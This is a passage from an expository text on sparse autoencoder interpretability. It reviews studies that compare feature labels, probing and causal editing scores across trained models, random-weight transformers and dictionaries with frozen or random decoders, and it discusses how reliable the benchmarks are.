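Feature 946 is as good a "clean event" feature as 640 when judged by its strongest activations, but it does no better than chance among comparable events. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues kept only three of the 13 candidates, which are shown in the table. Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts they tested.

The average activation of 329 features rose or fell steadily with the share of auxiliary pulses. That is far more features than one would expect if they were unrelated to it, so chance was not the main problem. The researchers describe this as one broad axis of quality and brightness spread across many features, few of which are specific enough to name. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove these features, because their association with the concept is real.

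Even among clean events alone, feature 640 separated bright ones from dim ones, with a score of 0.82 on new data, so the researchers gave it the more careful name "bright-clean".

Their main criterion, an AUROC of at least 0.75, penalizes narrow features. A feature that is active on a fifth of the target events and never on the others scores only 0.6, and even a perfectly specific feature has to cover half of the target events to pass. Feature 261's score barely fell after matching, so it may be a narrow but genuine feature for auxiliary events. As in the sentiment study, a rejected feature isn't necessarily noise.

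The researchers also removed feature 640, whose name had been well tested, to see whether the model used it. The error in the estimated direction changed by 0.03°, about as much as when they removed unrelated features. Replacing the model's whole summary of the event with an average one moved the estimate by 56°. They then trained a second output on the same summary to predict how large the direction error would be. Removing feature 640 raised that prediction by about a third, so the feature was important to this output even though it was irrelevant to the direction estimate.

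Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why association is a poor guide to the effect of intervening on a feature. Ordinary text varies a model's activations only in certain directions. An intervention can push them in others, where the data contain no information about how the output will respond. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 35% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical ranking placed first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%.

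They picked that example after seeing the results, but their wider test covered four pairs of models and dictionaries. Where removing a feature had any effect, predictions based on the feature's association with the answer got the direction of the change right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, got it right in 91% to 97%. The association-based predictions may have scored below 50% because the association was measured only at the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

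## Features found in transformers with random weights

A feature can pass a correction for multiple tests and replicate on new data without reflecting anything the network learned, because the pattern may already be in the text and any network that processes the text may preserve it. One check is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned no concepts, so any features found in it must come from the text, the architecture or the method. If they look as good as a trained network's features, the quality of the trained network's features is not evidence that it learned them.

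### The dead salmon

Brain imaging has a well-known example of an analysis run where there was nothing to find. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. For every voxel (a small block of the image), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest.

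One cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column appeared active at a threshold of p < 0.001 with a minimum of three adjacent voxels. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass p < 0.001 by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a setting that allowed a 25% chance of at least one false positive.

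In one example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. The researchers expect these correlations, like the dead salmon's apparent brain activity, to disappear after a correction for multiple tests.

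Other patterns in random networks come from differences in the input, so correcting for chance can't remove them. The words "great" and "awful" enter the network as different vectors, and random layers keep them different. A classifier trained on the resulting vectors can therefore do better than guessing, even on new reviews. Its accuracy should be compared with that of classifiers trained on other random networks.

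The paper proposes a significance test for this. A researcher picks a measure of success $T$, such as a classifier's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ copies with different random weights. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network beats all of 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers compared linear probes, the simple classifiers used earlier to find first letters, on the trained BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they didn't significantly beat the probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the probes used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

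A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, but much of the information about location was already in the embeddings. Because the embeddings are learned too, this control measures what the later layers add, not what the whole model learned.

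### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the control on sparse autoencoders. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made five versions of each:

| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
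| Fully randomized | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Initial | Pythia's weights before training | Pythia's embeddings before training |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token occurs |

In the two randomized versions, the entries of each weight matrix were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the entries of the trained matrix. This kept the overall scale of the weights about the same.

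The noise control has trained layers, but its input contains no information about which token is which. Its features should therefore be impossible to name, so a labelling procedure that gave them high scores would be useless.

Heap and colleagues trained each dictionary on 100 million tokens of RedPajama. The dictionaries had 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features from each dictionary, and the labels were scored by fuzzing. The scores are AUROCs, as in the neutrino study, so guessing gives 0.5.

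At 70 million parameters, the randomized networks scored relatively low, although Heap and colleagues describe the results as similar to the trained network's. At 410 million, the scores did not distinguish trained from randomized networks. At 6.9 billion, the scores of trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the noise control's stayed close to 0.5.

For the largest model, the paper also lists the scores of individual features, two chosen at random from each of eight layers. The 16 trained features average 0.85. Features from each of the two randomized versions average 0.87, and those from the noise control average 0.49. With so few features, the difference between 0.85 and 0.87 means nothing, but both averages are much too far above 0.49 for the difference to be chance.

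In the fully randomized network, the embeddings carry no information about meaning. The only regularity is that a token has the same vector every time it occurs. Apparently that is enough for labels to score as well as they do on a trained network.

The dictionaries also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones, and much better than those of the noise control. The results were similar when Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries for two of the models on a billion tokens. Another common measure is how well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. This measure is uninformative here because a random network predicts badly with or without the replacement.

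This comparison is not the significance test described above, which needs about 20 random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such tests as needing little compute because many methods require no retraining, but a sparse autoencoder must be retrained for each random network. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of the largest model, so 20 random copies would take about 1,400 GPU hours.

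### One token or many

The features themselves differed from those in the trained networks. Many in the randomized networks were active on a single token, such as "record", "vegetables" or "&". The "&" feature came from layer 28, the deepest layer sampled, and its label had a perfect score of 1.0. The label is accurate, but the network didn't have to learn anything to have a feature that responds to ampersands.

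Some labels describe a token as if it were a concept. One feature in a randomized network has the label "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand" and a score of 0.92, but three of its five printed examples are "on the other hand". Another has a label about polite expressions of gratitude and a score of 0.95, but its printed examples all centre on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French *découvrir*. This feature may also respond to expressions of gratitude outside the printed examples, or the score may be wrong.

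To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy. Let $p_t$ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples. In bits, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t .$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0. If its activation is spread evenly over two tokens, the entropy is 1, and over eight tokens it is 3. The paper's printed values are on a smaller scale, but 0 still means a single token. The table averages the printed features from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with eight features behind each figure:

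| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy rises with depth in the trained network but not in the randomized ones. Heap and colleagues report the same pattern for their full samples. In the early layers, features from the trained network are about as closely tied to single tokens as features from the randomized networks. Nine of the 16 printed features from the trained network have an entropy above 0.4, while none of the 32 from the randomized networks do.

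One of these trained features, from layer 20, is active on parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its entropy is 0.64 and its score is 0.90. It is labeled only as covering parts of personal names, although all five printed examples are about actresses. Nothing in the tokens themselves connects these names, so nothing would lead a fully randomized network to group them.

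The trained network's lower scores in deep layers may partly reflect poor labels. For example, the five printed examples for one layer 28 feature are all about Procter & Gamble, but its label describes "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and it scored only 0.71. The average score can therefore obscure two differences that offset each other. Features in random networks are simpler, and features deep in a trained network are harder for a language model to describe.

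Entropy is useful only together with the label score. It does not measure meaning on its own, since the noise control has high entropy throughout. In the randomized networks, features spread over more tokens generally had worse labels. The trained network also had features that were spread over many tokens but still had accurate labels.

Low entropy doesn't always mean a feature is simple. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing would have an entropy near 0, even though detecting it requires recognising the context as well as the word. The measure also relies on top-activating examples, so if a feature is active at full strength on one token and more weakly on many others, the measure would miss the weaker activations.

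### Why a random network has features

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Only one of about 50,000 possible tokens occurs at each position, and most topics are absent from most passages. Suppose a vector $\mathbf{z}$ lists which of many possible things are present, with nearly all its entries zero, and the network's input is

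$$\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions for those things and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The matrix changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ the same, so a dictionary trained on the output can still find one direction for each thing, provided the matrix has not brought those directions too close together. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which this calculation leaves out.

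The second explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. To test this, the researchers made artificial data from 512 known directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. They passed this data and Gaussian noise with no sparse structure through a small random network with one hidden layer. They trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs, and compared how sparse the features could be for a given quality of reconstruction.

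As expected, the artificial data allowed much sparser features than the noise did when used as inputs. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that the random network gave its outputs a fairly sparse structure whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words as lists of numbers, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

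There is some evidence for both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. The second, that random layers create the sparsity, could explain good reconstructions regardless of the text. It can't explain good labels by itself, because a label is accurate only if the feature's activity follows the words. The fixed vector for each token ties that activity to the words.

### Shuffled weights and chess

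Two earlier comparisons favoured trained networks more clearly. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether their features described the model or only its data. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result. Shuffling keeps the same weight values but destroys their arrangement.

Many of the resulting features were active on single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, and the researchers could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

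This agrees with the Pythia results, in which random networks also contained mostly features for tokens. The studies differ more in how they count such features. A person looking for concepts will not be impressed by a feature for "span", but automated scoring gives the label "the word 'span'" as high a score as any other equally accurate label.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues report that automated scores also separated the trained and random versions of the one-layer model. Model size may be another factor. The randomized networks' scores were relatively low in the smallest Pythia model too, and the gap between trained and randomized networks shrank as the models grew.

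Geometry may explain this. The cosine similarity between two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.044 for the 512 dimensions of the smallest Pythia model and 0.016 for the 4,096 of the largest. The vectors for different tokens therefore overlap less in a wider random network, which should make it easier to learn a dictionary with a separate feature for a given token.

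Heap and colleagues suggest instead that features become more specific because the dictionaries grow with the models. One of their own results counts against this. When they cut the dictionary for the one-billion-parameter model from 64 features per dimension to two, and allowed only four active features per token, label scores stayed about the same.

The studies also differed in the part of the network they used. Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, where a token's original vector remains part of the total at every depth. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons inside a layer, which receive a transformed version of the stream. This difference could make single tokens easier to recover in the Pythia models, but neither group isolated its effect.

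For the other comparison, Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained transformers than with randomly weighted ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In language, a rare concept often has a rare word, such as "serendipitous", so a feature for the word looks like a feature for the concept. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once), need not be rare or have its own token.

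A fork also depends on where several pieces stand, so a network has to work it out from all the moves so far rather than just pass on the latest one. This suggests that a random network will do well on a test to the extent that single tokens reveal the answer. Many tests on ordinary text have this weakness, but a test of whether a feature tracks sarcasm, or which side is winning an argument, should have less of it.

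### What this means for a single feature

Heap and colleagues found that the average label score does not distinguish dictionaries for trained models from dictionaries for models with random weights. They do not claim that the dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more. An average score of 0.85 therefore does not show that a dictionary's features reflect learning, though some of them may.

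The Arabic-script feature is a good candidate for a feature that depends on training. Arabic text contains many different tokens, and in a fully randomized network their vectors are unrelated. Such a network could easily have a feature that activates only on one Arabic token. That feature would have 100% specificity for Arabic script but would miss almost all Arabic text. The feature that Bricken and colleagues found is active across the script, with a sensitivity of very roughly two-thirds.

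Sensitivity can therefore show that a token feature's name is too broad. If the random network's "vegetables" feature were named "healthy food", most of its activations would fit the name, but it wouldn't activate on "fruit" or "salad". To apply the control to a particular name, a researcher could find the feature in the random network's dictionary that best matches the same concept, then compare both proportions with those of the trained feature.

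A name such as "apostrophes" is harder to defend this way, because a random network could have an equally good feature for a single punctuation mark. The name would still be accurate, but evidence that the model learned something would have to come from the feature's effects. Bricken and colleagues tested this by giving Claude a feature's label and asking whether the feature makes a particular next token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. In a fully randomized network, a feature's effects on the output are arbitrary, so Claude should be right only about 50% of the time, even with a perfect label for the text that activates the feature.

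## Dictionaries whose directions are held at random values

A researcher can also leave the language model unchanged and randomize part of the dictionary, to see whether random directions can be labelled as accurately as learned ones.

### Learned features against random directions

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared the two, and the learned features won. They scored 150 features from a learned dictionary for the residual stream of Pythia-70M, and the same number from each of four alternatives:

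- random directions
- the individual numbers that make up the stream
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve.

GPT-4 labelled the features, and GPT-3.5 scored the labels by simulation on five strongly activating fragments and five random ones. In the early layers, the learned features scored far higher than the alternatives. Their lead shrank with depth. They scored about the same as ICA in layer 4 and had almost no lead in the final layer. The individual numbers in the stream were no easier to label than random directions, as with BERT's neurons.

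The comparison with random directions was somewhat uneven. A learned feature's encoder has a negative bias, so the feature stays off until the activation reaches far enough along its direction. Cunningham and colleagues gave the random directions no such threshold and only replaced their negative values with zero. A random direction was therefore active on half of all tokens on average, and a feature that is active that often is hard to describe. For PCA and ICA, they checked whether this mattered by limiting how many directions could be active on each token, and found that it explained only a small part of the gap. They did not run this check for random directions.

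They also measured how many features it takes to change a prediction. In sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", they copied feature activations from a version of the sentence with a different name. They had to copy fewer learned features than PCA directions to bring Pythia-410M's predictions equally close to those for the other name. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA, so sparsity seems to matter. This test did not include random directions.

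### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got a much less favourable result. They started with artificial data, for which they knew the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained dictionaries of 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and counted a true direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

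Two popular sparse autoencoder designs are BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. When all the directions were equally common, they explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions.

In a more realistic version, the most common directions occurred in about one data point in 16 and the least common in about one in 300,000. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of activations for each data point, recovered 43%.

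Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If the 297 that BatchTopK recovered were the 297 most common, they would account for about 60% of all occurrences, given the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose. So the dictionary found much of what was usually present but missed nearly all the rare directions. This matters because someone who names features is often looking for a rare concept.

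The data were also crowded, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, so each one interferes noticeably with the others. Even if an encoder was given all 3,200 directions and only measured how far a data point lies along each, dozens of inactive directions would score as high as a typical active one. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model had about 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, a ratio of 7%, compared with 20% here. If the model's own features are similarly sparse, they should be easier to recover.

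The directions in this test also occurred independently, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues think adding correlations would probably not help, and they tried a second artificial dataset, SynthSAEBench, that includes them. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three designs.

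*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports better results on the same benchmark, with average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79 for almost all of the 35 trained dictionaries. Chanin matched each of a dictionary's 4,096 features to a different one of the 16,384 true directions and averaged the cosines of these pairs, so unmatched true directions did not lower the score.

Even an imperfect decoder can match the true factors much better than a random dictionary does. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained TopK decoder as the starting point for an older dictionary-learning method. The decoder began with a score of 0.87 for matching the true factors on unfamiliar data, and reached 0.94 within five rounds. A random dictionary began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94.

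### Three partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three kinds that stay partly random:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value while the encoder trains as usual.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the directions that determine which text activates a feature stay random. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
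- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains as usual.

The main experiments used 73,728 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The researchers compared the dictionaries on four measures:

- **Reconstruction** is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains.
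- **The label score** is the accuracy on a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random passages, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels from up to 15 top-activating passages and also took the test, for 200 random features per dictionary.
- **Probing** picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or positive sentiment. It then measures how well a classifier can detect the concept from that feature alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
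- **Causal editing** copies some of the feature activations for one word, such as "Tokyo", into another, such as "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features per token:

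| Dictionary | Variance explained | Label score | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | Shown only in a chart | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained dictionaries on labels (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these results come from two different baselines, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for labels and editing.

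The frozen decoder did much worse than the trained dictionary at editing and reconstruction. With JumpReLU, it explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained dictionary. Its editing score was 0.55, but an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would leave all the others alone. The frozen decoder scored 0.05 above that baseline, and the trained dictionary scored 0.22 above it.

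One failed run confirms that editing scores near 0.5 mean little. A frozen-decoder dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. Fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.53 on that model and 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma, so a baseline could match them there without doing well.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests covering two designs, three layers and several versions of each baseline. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Six of the ten editing comparisons with no significant difference involved the soft-frozen decoder. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

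### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The match depends heavily on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how random the decoder's directions are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of these directions matching a given concept exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the decoder is very unlikely to align with a concept any better than chance.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a direction can get fairly close to a concept without matching it exactly. The paper does not work out how close, but the geometry is simple. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given concept, and the best of 73,728 has only about 0.09. Now suppose a direction starts with a cosine of $c$ and moves straight towards the concept until its cosine with its own starting point has fallen to $\tau$. Its cosine with the concept is then

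$$c\,\tau+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{1-\tau^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.8$, this gives 0.60 for a direction that starts at a right angle to the concept and 0.67 for the best random direction. So even a typical direction in the soft-frozen decoder can get more than six times as close to a concept as the best of 73,728 random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The second column below gives the formula's value for each limit, and the other columns give the team's results. All the decoders in this table started from uniformly random directions, so the bottom row differs slightly from the figures for the frozen decoder above.

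| Minimum cosine with the start | Cosine a direction can reach with a concept | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 to 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

With a minimum cosine of 0.95, each direction can turn at most 18 degrees from its random value. Allowing this small turn raises the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, most of the way to the fully trained dictionary's 0.85 and 0.72.

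Korznikov and colleagues see this as evidence of "lazy training", in which a dictionary improves through small adjustments to its random starting directions without finding new ones. They also saw signs of it in ordinary training. One JumpReLU dictionary explained 0.80 of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to where they had started, and 0.86 at the end.

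Small adjustments seem to account for much of the soft-frozen decoder's performance, but they can still be meaningful. A turn of 18 degrees can raise a direction's cosine with a concept from about zero to 0.31. The decoder's results show that a dictionary can do well without matching concepts exactly, but not that random directions do as well as learned ones.

### Two of the tests ignore the decoder

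Probing hardly changes from row to row in the table, and one of Chanin's experiments explains why. He took a public Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features and shuffled its decoder directions. Each feature was still active on the same text, but it now contributed some other feature's direction. He also tested a dictionary with random weights throughout, adjusted to have the same number of active features:

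| Dictionary | Probing with five features | Label score | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random throughout | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined the editing score but left the label and probing scores unchanged, because those scores depend only on when features are active. Freezing a decoder during training can affect those scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns.

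A trained encoder changes how the label scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* should be interpreted. One of the paper's example labels is "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". If a feature with that label comes from a dictionary with a soft-frozen decoder, its encoder was trained, so it may well be active on just those words. Two of the three baselines learned when each feature should be active, although Korznikov and colleagues describe their baselines as producing interpretable features "despite never learning them". Their result does show that a good label is poor evidence about the direction a feature contributes to the reconstruction, which people rely on when they turn a feature up or down.

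The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three baselines for testing names, because a name describes the text that activates a feature. Its labels scored clearly lower than the trained dictionary's. This agrees with what Cunningham and colleagues found for random directions, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Even so, about 30% of the frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7. With 160 of 73,728 features active at a time, the average feature is active on only 0.2% of tokens, the ones furthest along its direction. As with the random directions in BERT, the text at that extreme may be similar just because the model places similar text close together. A label score of 0.7 is therefore not evidence that a feature's encoder learned anything. Chanin's random dictionary averaged 0.694 on a slightly different version of the test.

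### Uniformly random directions are easy to beat

A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose 100 of 2,304 perpendicular directions account for 90% of the variance. A uniformly random direction has, on average, only about 4% of its squared length in those 100 (100/2304), so it points mostly along directions in which the activations barely vary. A learned dictionary can therefore outperform a random one just by aligning with the high-variance directions, which PCA also does without finding any concepts.

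Drawing the random directions from a bell-curve distribution with the same covariance as the real activations makes the comparison fairer. The covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which of their components vary together. In the example, about 90% of a typical direction's squared length would then lie in the 100 important dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues tried both kinds of random start. These are the results for BatchTopK with a frozen decoder:

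| Activations | Uniform directions | Matched covariance | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Matching the covariance closed about 30% of the gap in explained variance each time. It changed the probing scores by about 0.02, up or down, and the editing scores by less than 0.01. So a dictionary's advantage in reconstruction over uniformly random directions comes partly from fitting where the activations vary, but mostly from something else.

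Matching the covariance made the frozen encoder perform worse. On layer 12 of Gemma, its explained variance fell from 0.48 to 0.11, possibly because many features then read from the same few dimensions and are active together. In their main results, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever initialization worked better for each baseline, which makes the baselines harder to beat.

The dictionary's size also matters, because a large enough set of random directions can reconstruct almost anything. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, so subtracting the right amount of that direction removes about 0.8% of the vector's squared length. After 160 such steps, each using the direction that best fits the remainder, about 28% (0.992¹⁶⁰) would be left. By this rough calculation, 160 directions chosen from the random set could reconstruct about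 70% of pure noise.

An SAE can't search step by step like this because its encoder chooses all the active features at once, which may be why the frozen decoder reached only 0.43 with uniform directions. But the calculation shows why high explained variance in a very large dictionary is weak evidence that its directions are meaningful.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

A baseline can also appear to match a trained dictionary because the test is too noisy to distinguish them. The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin examined six SAEBench tests in May 2026.

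He first ran each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. From the spread in scores, he calculated how large a difference between two dictionaries must be to be reliable when each is tested once. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one feature, 0.016 for the label score and 0.004 for causal editing.

On probing, the frozen decoder scored 0.69 and the trained dictionary 0.72. That gap is too small to be reliable on this basis, though Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three seeds. The label threshold assumes 1,000 features per dictionary. They used 200, which would roughly double the threshold, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 could also be noise. Their editing scores varied by about 0.05 between seeds. The results fit either a real match or a modest advantage for the trained dictionary.

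Chanin then tracked the scores while dictionaries trained. Two of the six tests sometimes gave lower scores as training went on, although the dictionaries were presumably getting better. The first, spurious correlation removal, measures whether switching off a few features can remove a bias from a classifier. The second, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off features can damage one classifier without damaging similar ones. He recommends against using either test.

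Among four dictionaries that differed in only one setting, a different one scored best for each of three training seeds on several tests, including probing with one feature.

Finally, Chanin compared scores with the true quality of dictionaries trained on artificial data. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Probing did much better. In tests that resembled real concepts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well the learned directions matched the true ones, depending on how many features the probe used. But on the easier tests, almost every dictionary scored above 0.99 when the probe used 16 features, even though the dictionaries' average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the label score or causal editing this way, because artificial activations come with no text to label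 and no model to edit.

The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, though even it separated variants of the same design poorly. The training results come from one model, Gemma 2 2B, and the artificial-data results come mainly from one version of SynthSAEBench, so the ranking of the tests could change with other models or artificial data.

As Chanin says, his study complements the frozen baselines. The dictionary with random weights throughout scored lower than the trained one on all six tests, so the tests do reflect some of what training achieves. But it still scored 0.744 on probing with five features, compared with 0.858 for the trained dictionary. A random dictionary can therefore score in the 0.70s on this test, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

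### Frozen decoders as a routine control

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show how such a baseline can change the interpretation of a result. They trained dictionaries on satellite data from AlphaEarth, a model that describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers. They compared the features with existing maps, whose categories they sorted into 20 groups, such as water and cropland.

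Of the learned features, 88% matched at most one group, while the typical AlphaEarth number matched 12. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder produced similarly narrow features, so Benson and colleagues attribute the narrowness to sparsity rather than to training having found features for particular kinds of land. Most of the learned features matched no group, which also counts as narrow on this measure.

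The trained dictionaries, however, reconstructed better, leaving only an eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen one. For layer 12 of Gemma, the trained dictionary left about a third as much unexplained as the frozen decoder (0.15 against 0.43). The satellite study has no text or written labels, so it provides little evidence about naming, but the baseline did separate the effect of sparsity from that of the learned directions.

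Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines with the same data and settings, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each test separately. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training all three baselines adds about 36 GPU-hours per seed.

The claims in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* have become more cautious. An earlier abstract, reproduced on the paper's Hugging Face page, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted there called them "barely better than random baselines". The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing says instead that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The paper also says it is not a verdict on SAEs as a method.

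Dictionaries with severely constrained directions can get good label scores, and several common tests do not reliably distinguish them from fully trained ones. But the baseline that came closest to full training overall could still learn a good deal, and those with fully random directions did clearly worse on reconstruction and, in most comparisons, on editing.

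## The same dictionary trained twice

A feature that beats a random baseline could still be an accident of one training run. Training starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary with about the same loss. The usual check is to train the dictionary again on the same activations from a different start and see whether the feature appears again.

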